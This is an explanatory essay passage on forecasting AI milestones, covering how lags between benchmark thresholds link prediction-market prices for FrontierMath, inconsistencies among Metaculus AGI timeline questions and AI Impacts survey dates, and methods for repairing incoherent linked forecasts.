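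The uncertainty about the rule therefore affects only the timing part of the forecast. The March ladder scores log₂ 0.73, or about −0.5, on whether the milestone would be reached, regardless of how the rule is read. Its timing score beats the constant hazard's by 0.15 bits if the solution counts as June and by 0.47 bits if it counts as July. Part of that advantage came from the suspiciously low probability for the last three months of the year, which left more for the earlier periods. A doubtful forecast like this can score well on a single ladder, so the result is weak evidence of how well traders can predict when AI milestones will happen.

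## When the threshold and the deadline both differ

The chance of a 90% score by the end of year 2 does not logically limit the chance of an 80% score by the end of year 1, but few forecasters would treat the two as unrelated. If 90% usually follows 80% within a few months, a good chance of 90% by the end of year 2 suggests a good chance of 80% by the end of year 1. To say how good, a forecaster must estimate the lag between reaching 80% and reaching 90%.

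### The lag as a bridge

Suppose 90% always follows 80% exactly four months later. A model then reaches 80% by the end of August if and only if a model reaches 90% by the end of December. These are two descriptions of one event, so they have the same probability. In symbols, if a harder threshold k′ always arrives a time D after an easier threshold k, then T(k′) = T(k) + D, and

P(T(k) ≤ t) = P(T(k′) ≤ t + D)

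The forecaster takes the easier question's deadline, adds the lag, and looks up the harder threshold's probability at that later date.

When the lag varies, what matters is how it compares with the gap between the two deadlines. In the invented benchmark family, that gap is 12 months. Both "80% by the end of year 1" and "90% by the end of year 2" happen in 7 of the 20 histories. In one history, a model reaches 80% in year 1 but no model reaches 90% by the end of year 2, so the lag is longer than the gap. In two others, both scores arrive during year 2, so the lag is shorter. The easier question's probability is the harder one's, plus the first case and minus the second:

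40% = 45% + 5% − 10%

Information about the lag can restore the limits that logic didn't provide. If the lag is certainly at least as long as the gap between the deadlines, nothing needs subtracting, and the harder question's probability is a minimum for the easier one's. If the lag can't be longer than the gap, the harder question's probability is a maximum. The ordinary rule for questions with the same deadline is the special case where the gap is zero and the lag can't be negative.

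### Why the average lag can mislead

On another invented test, a model has a 40% chance of reaching 80% in month 6 and a 60% chance of reaching it in month 18. In either case, it then takes either 2 or 14 more months to reach 90%, with equal probability.

| 80% arrives | Lag | 90% arrives | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 2 months | Month 8 | 20% |
| Month 6 | 14 months | Month 20 | 20% |
| Month 18 | 2 months | Month 20 | 30% |
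| Month 18 | 14 months | Month 32 | 30% |

The chance of reaching the 80% threshold by the end of month 12 is 40%. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate this knowing only the chances for the 90% threshold and the average lag between the two, which is 8 months. Adding the lag to month 12 gives month 20, and the chance of reaching 90% by then is 70%. As an estimate, 70% is 30 percentage points too high, mostly because it includes the histories in which 80% was reached in month 18 and 90% followed quickly.

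It is better to apply each possible lag separately and average the results. The chance of 90% is 20% by month 14 and 70% by month 26, which average to 45%. The remaining error of 5 points comes from ignoring that a long lag tends to go with a late 90%. The exact formula includes this:

P(T(k) ≤ t) = Σ P(D = d) × P(T(k′) ≤ t + d | D = d)

Among the histories with a 14-month lag, the chance of reaching the 90% threshold by month 26 is 40%, not 70%. Among those with a 2-month lag, the chance of reaching it by month 14 is 40%, not 20%. These conditional chances give the right answer, 40%.

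Using the average lag causes little error when the harder threshold's probability rises in a nearly straight line over the dates in question, and the most error when the probability rises in steps, as it does with contests and big model releases.

In practice, the lag between the thresholds probably also depends on the arrival date, since slow progress delays both thresholds and lengthens the time between them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to give more aggressive forecasts for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. They presumably expected shorter lags as well. A forecaster who is unsure whether progress will be fast or slow can use the bridge once under each theory, with different dates and lags, and then weight the two answers by how plausible the theories are.

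### Estimating the lag from past scores

FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. All four tiers are separate from FrontierMath: Open Problems.

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in late 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. By October 2025, the best single run on Tiers 1–3 had reached 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which was available by late March 2026.

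The record therefore rose by 21 points in about five months, or roughly 4 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 85% about five weeks after 80%, and 90% two and a half months after 80%. Measured from late 2024, the pace was closer to 3 points a month, which would lengthen those gaps to seven weeks and a little over three months. Both estimates assume that the pace stays the same near the top of the scale, where no model had yet scored and the remaining problems may well be the hardest.

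Scores also don't rise smoothly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record from 19% to 31% in January 2026, so the lag between 20% and 30% was zero. Suppose the record jumps 12 points every three months, which is still 4 points a month. The lag between two thresholds 5 points apart is then always either zero or three months. About 58% of the time one model crosses both, and the other 42% of the time successive models do. The average lag is still about five weeks.

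### Noise and changes in test settings

A difference of 5 points is also close to the noise in the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3, plus or minus 3 points. That score counts ten problems as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. If the model had solved all ten, it would have scored about 41%.

Tier 4 scores are noisier because Epoch AI scored models on only 48 of its problems, so each one was worth about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems but together solved eight different ones. When several models are close to a threshold, the first to pass it may have done so by chance.

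Test settings matter about as much. A version of GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch AI's usual limit on how much text a model can process, and 29% under a limit ten times as high. Epoch AI adopted the higher limit in November 2025, so part of the rise in its records around then may be due to the higher limit.

A forecaster also has to check that past scores measure what the question counts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, and the model solved 46% of the problems at least once, though a typical run solved far fewer. ChatGPT Agent solved 49% at least once in 16 runs, but only 27% in a single run. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* listed a recent "result of 49%" among the reasons to expect a Yes. If that was the ChatGPT Agent figure, it was the wrong one to extrapolate from, because the question was about average accuracy.

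### Faulty problems and the corrected test

Faulty problems can cap the score. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores about 90%. Raising the score from 80% to 85% then requires solving 94% of the sound problems instead of 89%, which cuts the mistakes on them by about half. The lag between those two scores could be much longer than the lag for a five-point gain lower on the scale. If the cap lies between 80% and 85%, no model will reach 85%, and the bridge leaves out every future in which a model reaches only 80%.

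Traders knew about this problem but underestimated it. Commenters on one Manifold market cited error rates of 5% and 10%. Epoch AI originally estimated 7%, and in October 2025 it used 10% as a cautious figure. On 11 May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5.

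If a third of the old problems were impossible to get right, the highest possible score on that test was about 67%, so no model could have reached 80%.

The correction also makes old and new scores hard to compare, so a forecaster can't treat the difference between the old record and a new one as progress. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old test. That would be 75% of the sound problems if no model could get credit on a third of the test, and about 87% if the same was true of every problem that Epoch AI later corrected or removed. Both figures assume that the model got no credit on faulty problems and that these were otherwise as hard as the rest.

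### The grid of FrontierMath questions

On 19 April 2026, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 45%, and its *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 35%. The two markets have the same deadline and nearly identical rules. Both accept any credible report of a model's average accuracy and count only the original benchmark, without Tier 4. The creator of the 85% market confirmed that a company could use its own software and more computing power than Epoch AI does. Polymarket priced a score of 90% or more at about 22–24% in April and May.

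These prices fall as the threshold rises, as they should, but that doesn't show that they are well informed. With about nine months left, an automated account bet against 80%, citing a record of 29%, although GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50%. The account also cited an Epoch AI analysis as showing that current architectures would level off around 70%, but Epoch AI had estimated how many problems the models of October 2025 could solve between them if run repeatedly. It had separately projected that a single model would score 70% in the first half of 2026.

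A third market seems to contradict the others. On 9 May, Manifold's *Before what year will Al achieve 85% or higher score* gave these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 4% | Before 2026 |
| 1 January 2027 | 17% | During 2026 |
| 1 January 2028 | 49% | During 2027 |
| 1 January 2029 | 9% | During 2028 |
| 1 January 2030 | 12% | During 2029 |
| 1 January 2035 | 10% | From 2030 to 2034 |

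Only one answer can win, although the answers' titles could suggest that each price covers everything before its date. Under the rule, a score reached before 2026 resolves the market to the first answer. The price for 2029 is also lower than the price for 2028, which couldn't happen if each price included the earlier years. The prices add up to 101%, as rounded prices for exclusive answers might.

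The first two answers add up to a 21% chance of a score of at least 85% before 2027, slightly below Polymarket's price for a score of at least 90%. The first answer's 4% should already have been zero, because Metaculus had resolved its question on 85% before 2026 as No. Removing it and scaling the other prices to add up to 100% gives a chance of about 18% before 2027 and 68% before 2028.

Correcting the expired answer therefore widens the contradiction. The gap with Manifold's own 35% is even larger, and it is in the wrong direction, because "85% or higher" is slightly easier to meet than "above 85%". The 35% market had 112 traders and the one with dated answers had 11, so the low figure is probably the result of too little trading. Epoch AI's announcement about faulty problems can't explain the low figure, because the announcement came two days later.

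The grid below uses the 35% price and puts the figures from the small market in brackets.

| Score | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 0% | 45% | Missing |
| Above 85% | 0% | 35% (18%) | (68%) |
| 90% or more | 0% | 22–24% | Missing |

The zeros follow from the record score, which was around 40% at the end of 2025. Manifold also had a larger market on the 2028 deadline, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, with 230 traders. It stood at 58% in July 2025, but that price is too old to compare with prices from the following spring.

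### Filling in "above 80% before 2028"

The bridge can fill the missing cell in the top row, using the chance of 85% at the end of 2027 and somewhat later. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Play-money prices are probabilities, nothing important changed between 19 April and 9 May, and "above 85%" means the same as "85% or higher".
- The chance of 85% before 2027 is 35%, from the larger market. The small market is used only to divide up the remaining 65%. It put 80 points on the years after 2026, of which 49 were on 2027 and 9 on 2028.
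- A model will reach 85% before 2035, because the small market has no answer for "later" or "never".
- The hazard is constant between deadlines.
- The lag from 80% to 85% has a 50% chance of being zero, a 30% chance of being three months and a 20% chance of being a year. The first two reflect the jumps in past scores, and the last allows for slow progress near the top. These weights are a judgement.
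- The lag doesn't depend on when a model reaches 85%.
- The test and the rule about what counts stay the same.

The chance of 85% before 2028 is then 35% + 65% × 49/80, or 75%. Adding 65% × 9/80 gives 82% before 2029.

| Lag | Chance of this lag | 85% must arrive by | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | End of 2027 | 75% |
| 3 months | 30% | End of March 2028 | 77% |
| 12 months | 20% | End of 2028 | 82% |

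The weighted average is 77%, so that is the estimate for a score above 80% before 2028.

The same lags can be tested on the 80% threshold before 2027, for which the market gives a probability of 45%. The lags give 47%, which is close. Using only the average lag, 3.3 months, would give 50%. For the 2028 cell, using only the average makes almost no difference, because the probability of reaching 85% is rising slowly by then.

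The lag affects the estimate least. Even if it were certainly zero or certainly a year, the estimate would only move between 75% and 82%. Relying on the small market alone would lower it to 71%. The assumption that 85% is reachable matters more. A 20% chance that faulty problems put both thresholds permanently out of reach would lower the estimate from 77% to 64%. In April, a forecaster would have gained more from checking the benchmark's error rate than from refining the lag.

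### The scores after June 2026

In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's figures in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. *AI in math* shows that the model also ranked first on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, with a record score of 170. The corrected version was still current in mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

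The record on Tiers 1–3 is therefore at least 87%, and GPT-6 Astra has probably raised it above 90%. The Tier 4 score doesn't guarantee that, even though Tier 4 is meant to be harder. Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher on Tier 4 than on the lower tiers, and any errors left in the lower tiers would reduce a model's score there.

The main question for the grid is whether the corrected test counts as the "original" benchmark. One trader had suggested allowing for small tweaks and corrections, and the creator replied only that the original benchmark counts. Changes to more than 40% of the problems are hard to call small. But the creator was answering a question about added problems such as Tier 4, and most of the June changes repaired existing problems.

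If the corrected test counts, a score of 87% satisfies both the 80% and the 85% questions, for 2027 and for 2028. If only the uncorrected test counts, both will probably resolve No, because its faulty problems made those scores unattainable. The two questions are therefore very unlikely to resolve differently. From June onwards, they should have had nearly the same probability, roughly the chance that the creator accepts the corrected test, rather than the 10-point difference they had in April.

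A change in the test can also greatly shorten the lag between thresholds. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and a model had passed both 80% and 85% on it before the end of the month. That lag was at most 18 days, but only because the test was new and the models were already good at it. The Tier 4 scores better indicate the pace because they come from the same version. Claude Fable 5 passed 85% in June, and a model had passed 90% by 3 September, a lag of less than 12 weeks.

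## Forecasts of the time between a weaker and a stronger milestone

The FrontierMath estimate needed a guess about the lag because no market covered it directly. Metaculus has a question on a similar lag, the number of months between a weak AGI (artificial general intelligence) and the first superintelligent AI. It also has separate questions on when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will arrive. The forecast lag doesn't match the gap between those two forecast dates.

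In a copy of Metaculus's question list stored on 26 October 2026, the median forecast is 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, 38 months later. The median forecast for the lag between the two is 28.1 months. Adding that to the first date gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI.

### An old complaint and the replies

A user of the forum LessWrong raised the problem in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* when the mismatch was about three times as large. The mismatch was even larger a year before the latest copy, according to the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

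| Figures from | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months between the medians | Forecast lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 26 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 33 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28 |

One commenter blamed the mismatch on a small, poorly motivated pool of traders who had left arbitrage opportunities unused. But Metaculus doesn't take bets, so a forecaster who notices the mismatch can't collect a sure profit and can only hope for a better score many years from now.

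Other replies suggested that different people answer each question, and that people forget to update old forecasts. The numbers of forecasters support the first explanation. By October 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the date of weakly general AI and only 357 had forecast the lag, so at most a fifth of the first group answered both questions.

Some of the lag forecasts also appear to be out of date. The lag question gained only 25 forecasters in the year to October 2026. In that time, the median forecast date for general AI moved 31 months earlier, while the median lag shortened by less than five months.

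In the October copy, the lower quartile for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, was also already in the past, but this may be because of how the question resolves rather than because of old forecasts. Under Metaculus's published rule, the question resolves to the date someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the system is judged to have met the criteria later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably put some probability on past dates.

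The definitions may also differ. The LessWrong user reported that the lag question defined strong AI the same way as the question on general AI, but couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI it used. The lag question's title asks about superintelligence, which sounds harder to achieve than general AI. Forecasters who relied on the title alone should have predicted a longer lag than the wait for general AI, so the short forecast is more puzzling if that is what they did.

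### Why medians don't subtract

The most interesting reply was that the three medians needn't fit together even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose there are three equally likely ways the future could go:

| World | Weak AI | Lag | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 10 years | 2037 |
| B | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| C | 2035 | 2 years | 2037 |

The median date is 2028 for weak AI and 2037 for strong AI, a gap of nine years, but the median lag between the two is two years. These figures are consistent because each median comes from a different world. The median date for weak AI comes from world B, and the median lag comes from world C.

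Each row of the table can also represent a forecaster who is certain of one future. All three forecasters are consistent, but the difference between the crowd's median dates for the two milestones still doesn't equal its median forecast of the time between them.

The average lag equals the difference between the average dates. The average date is 2030 for weak AI and a third of the way through 2034 for strong AI, so the average lag is 4⅓ years. But an average is a poor summary of a forecast with a long tail. In mid-2025, Metaculus showed a median lag of 30 months and a 12% chance of a lag of more than 600 months, which alone adds at least 73 months to the average.

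The gap between the median dates equals the median lag if the lag never varies, or if a later arrival of weak AI always comes with a longer lag. Rearranging the lags in the table to 1, 2 and 10 years would put strong AI in 2028, 2030 and 2045. World B would then have the middle value for both dates and for the lag, so the median dates would be two years apart, the same as the median lag.

### How much of the gap this can explain

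The published quartiles put some limits on the date of general AI, if the lag question measures the time between weakly general AI and general AI. In the October 2026 copy, the quartiles are 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI, and 8.45 and 117 months for the lag.

There is a 25% chance that weakly general AI arrives before its lower quartile, 23 September 2026, and a 25% chance that the lag to general AI is shorter than its lower quartile, 8.45 months. The chance that neither happens is at least 50%, and in that case general AI arrives in June 2027 or later. By the same argument, the upper quartiles imply at least a 50% chance that it arrives by August 2039. The median for general AI could therefore fall anywhere between those dates, and November 2030 is well inside the range.

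Whether the crowd's forecasts are consistent depends on whether late arrivals of the weaker milestone go with long lags. If they always do, the medians can be added, which gives a median of January 2030 for general AI. If the lag is unrelated to the arrival date, a rough calculation with a smooth curve through each set of quartiles gives late 2031. This is later than the sum because both forecasts have long tails towards late dates. Late arrivals probably tend to go with longer lags, as with benchmark scores, so the right median should be between these two dates. The crowd's median of November 2030 is between them, so its ten-month difference from the sum needs no other explanation.

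The October 2025 mismatch is harder to explain. The same calculation gives July 2030 if late arrivals of weakly general AI are always followed by long lags, and about spring 2033 if arrival date and lag are unrelated. The crowd's median was June 2033, so its forecasts are consistent only if the pace of progress before weakly general AI is almost unrelated to the pace afterwards. That is hard to believe, so some of the 35-month mismatch probably came from different crowds, old forecasts or different definitions.

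Two medians can still contradict each other when one event can't come later than the other. The page for casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) also listed a question on the lag until a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. If every superintelligent AI would count as an oracle, the oracle can't arrive later, so each quartile of its lag should be no higher than the matching quartile for superintelligent AI.

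| Lag from weak AGI, late October 2025 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent oracle | 5 months | 22 months | 159 months |
| Superintelligent AI | 9 months | 33 months | 135 months |

The upper quartiles are in the wrong order. Only 240 people had answered the question about the oracle and 332 the one about the superintelligent AI, so a few people who answered just one of them could have caused this.

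### What the two AI questions require

The names suggest that a general AI must also be a weakly general one. The criteria only partly support this.

| Skill | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by seeming human in typed chat | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
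| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what ambiguous pronouns refer to | At least 90% on average on Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' questions from many subjects |
| School mathematics | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | None |
| Programming | None | At least 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer each |
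| Video games | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | None |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent |

A system that passes the longer Turing test would almost certainly pass the easier one. A system that meets the criteria for general AI would also very likely manage the pronouns and the school mathematics, although the rule doesn't require them. But it could assemble the model car and pass the other general tests without anyone having trained it on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Meeting the criteria for general AI therefore doesn't guarantee meeting those for weakly general AI.

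The practical effect may be small. If a general AI existed, someone could presumably have it learn the game within weeks, and a credible statement from its developers that it could would also count. But the order of the two dates depends on someone running the test or making the statement, and a lag measured from that moment could be very short. The lag forecast is partly consistent with this, since a lag of less than about a day had a 1% chance in the mid-2025 copy.

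The general question has also become slightly easier. The version quoted in the LessWrong post required at least 75% on every subject in Hendrycks and colleagues' test and 90% on average. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* required only the 90% average. That copy gave a median of September 2032 for general AI, so the median moved almost two years earlier between March and October, after the change.

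### One Atari game left

By early 2026, AI had reportedly met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI, leaving only the Atari game. In a post relayed by Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-4.5 with passing an equivalent of the Loebner Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with meeting the SAT criterion.

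Those are three different models, while the question requires one system to do everything. This is probably a minor obstacle, because newer models tend to keep the language and mathematics skills of older ones. The main obstacle is the game, which the system has to learn from the screen with standard controls and limited practice. An AI company has little commercial reason to attempt this with a language model.

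In spring 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had an earlier median, 29 January 2026, even though it required an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes rather than 100 hours. However, a program built only for games could satisfy that question, and fewer people had answered it (61).

The leftover criterion helps explain why the two medians moved in opposite directions. Between the LessWrong post and October 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved almost 17 months later, while the median for general AI moved more than two months earlier. In March 2026, according to Blockchain.News, Mollick pointed out that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People were increasingly forecasting when someone would complete one old video game under the right conditions, so the later date for weak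 AGI doesn't show pessimism about AI in general.

It also makes the lag ambiguous. A forecaster who goes by the ordinary meaning of "weak AGI" may think it arrived some time ago and count from then. Someone who follows the criteria starts counting only when an AI passes the Atari test, and may expect general AI soon afterwards. The two could agree on when general AI will arrive but give lags that differ by years.

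### Every task and every occupation

A survey avoids some of these problems because its organisers can decide who answers which question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will outperform people at everything. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe two versions of the question:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
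- Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions exclude aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For both, respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

If an occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, which is the stricter milestone. In every edition, however, the researchers forecast full automation much later than HLMI.

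| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The forecasts were already old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, but they show that the gap has persisted. The organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses belonging to authors at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

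The use of medians doesn't explain this gap. Subtracting medians can give the wrong lag, but if one event can't come later than another, its median date can't be later either. Differences between the two groups of respondents are also unlikely to explain it. In 2023, the organisers randomly assigned the HLMI question to 1,714 respondents and the FAOL question to 774. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so the two groups should have had similar views. No individual in the table gave contradictory forecasts, because each person saw only one version of the question.

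### What could explain the gap between the surveys' two dates

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause, but suggest it may be a framing effect, in which people answer differently because of how a question is asked. The same survey shows a clear framing effect in its HLMI forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023, the first method put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. If that change can double the wait, a different name for the milestone could plausibly have a large effect too. But the gap between the milestones was larger, with full automation 93 years away, almost four times the 24 years for HLMI when both methods are combined.

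Another difference between the questions is that respondents forecasting HLMI, but not those forecasting FAOL, were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain the gap, many researchers would have to expect a disruption that delays AI by decades and think of it without being prompted.

The other difference in the lead-up seems more likely to matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and forecast its date too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate has a concrete reason to give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI group got no such prompt, and may have pictured tasks as small and well defined, without the physical work and vague responsibilities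 of a whole occupation.

Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to set adoption aside, because "full automation of labor" suggests that machines have actually taken over the work. Even specialists have read it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording explicitly excludes that requirement.

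The size of the gap depends partly on the curve fitting. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Half the respondents were asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves are extrapolated beyond 2073, including the part that determines a date like 2116. The gap was much smaller at the early end of the 2023 forecasts, where HLMI reached a 10% chance in 2027 and FAOL in 2037. A ten-year gap is still a contradiction if HLMI implies FAOL, but it depends much less on the curve fitting.

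A third method gave a date close to the HLMI date. The survey asked people what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their own research area had made since they began working in it. At the same rate, the rest would take a median of 19 more years. This estimate ignores any acceleration and covers only single areas, so it only weakly supports the HLMI date, but it makes the FAOL date look like the outlier. Asking the same people about both HLMI and FAOL, in random order, would be a better test.

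### The lag to vastly superhuman AI

The survey also asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance for two years and 60% for 30 years. If the hazard is constant between those two points, the chance reaches 50% about 22 years after HLMI.

The median lag to superintelligence on Metaculus is a little over two years, even though it starts from weak AGI, a much lower bar than HLMI. If Metaculus forecasters and the survey respondents agreed about progress and meant roughly the same thing by the final milestone, the lag from weak AGI would be at least as long as the survey's lag from HLMI, but the two groups clearly don't agree. The three years of AI progress between the survey and the latest Metaculus figures may explain part of the difference, but the Metaculus median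 was already about 26 months at the time of the LessWrong post. A forecaster who takes a lag from one group and a starting date from the other would be combining two incompatible views of how AI develops.

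## How far to move when linked forecasts disagree

In the AI Impacts survey, each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none of them could notice that the two dates contradicted each other. Crowds and markets often produce linked forecasts the same way, with different people answering each question. If a stricter question has a higher probability than a looser one, at least one of the forecasts has to move, but the rules of probability don't determine which one or how far.

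### An added cause makes an event seem likelier

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters on such a pair in work published in 1983. They questioned 115 people, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second question is stricter, but the group that answered it gave an average estimate more than three times as high. Another pair of questions for the forecasters and one for students had similar results.

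| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

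Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, and that this high probability raises their estimate for both events together. If so, the stricter forecast was too high. But the mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to suspension that the first group hadn't considered, in which case the looser forecast was too low. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Similarly, a forecaster who finds two market prices in the wrong order can't tell from the order alone whether the stricter one is too high or the looser one too low.

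People make fewer ordering errors when they see plain thresholds side by side. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford students to rank possible results by likelihood for a runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. No student ranked a mile under 4:00 as more likely than a mile under 4:06. But 76% ranked "second half-mile under 1:55 and mile under 4:00" as more likely than at least one of its two parts. For AI milestones, such errors are therefore probably most common when the stricter question includes a plausible story, such as a named company releasing a new model that then scores 90%.

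People also make this error outside stories. In another problem, 59 people chose which of two colour sequences to bet on in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. 63% preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to the same sequence without the final green, although the longer one can't appear unless the shorter one does. Most people can follow the logic once someone points it out. When 88 others read two arguments about a similar pair, 76% picked the valid one.

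### Forecasts that ignore the deadline

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies, tested whether people adjust their forecasts for the deadline. In 2012 it asked some forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Nobody saw both questions.

| Group | Within three months | Within six months | Six months, if the hazard is constant |
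|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

Superforecasters are the most accurate 2% of participants each year. The last column extends each group's three-month forecast at a constant hazard. The regular forecasters hardly reacted to the deadline. They seem to have weighed the arguments for and against the regime's survival without asking how soon it might fall. This was an extreme case. In the project's other tests, regular forecasters did adjust for the deadline, but too little. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call the skill of adjusting for such differences scope sensitivity, and count it among the skills that superforecasters learned with practice. It applies to quantities as well as dates, so it also covers thresholds.

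The two forecasts of 40% and 41% are in the right order, so they would pass a consistency check. A forecaster who checks only the order will miss the more common mistake of leaving too small a gap between the forecasts.

Some people also get the order wrong when they answer every question themselves. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports a survey that asked older people in India for their chances of surviving one, five and ten years. About 26% gave themselves a better chance of surviving five years than one, and 27% a better chance of surviving ten years than one. Prices on Polymarket's conflict ladders were clearly out of order on only 0.6% of ladder-days. Traders there could profit from a violation, while the survey respondents had no reason to check their answers.

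### The smallest repair

Suppose the forecast is 40% for the stricter question (S) and 30% for the looser one (L). The simplest repair is to change both as little as possible until S is no longer above L. If "as little as possible" means minimizing the sum of squared changes, both move to 35%.

A forecaster who trusts one question more can give it more weight. With weights w_S and w_L, the repaired value is the weighted average:

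(w_S × 0.40 + w_L × 0.30) / (w_S + w_L)

If S gets three times the weight of L, both move to 37.5%. Pairs already in the right order don't change.

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* applies the same idea to a panel of judges who have each forecast different events. It replaces all their forecasts with the coherent set that minimizes the sum of squared changes. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi had proposed this rule as the coherent approximation principle.

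### Why the repaired pair scores better in total

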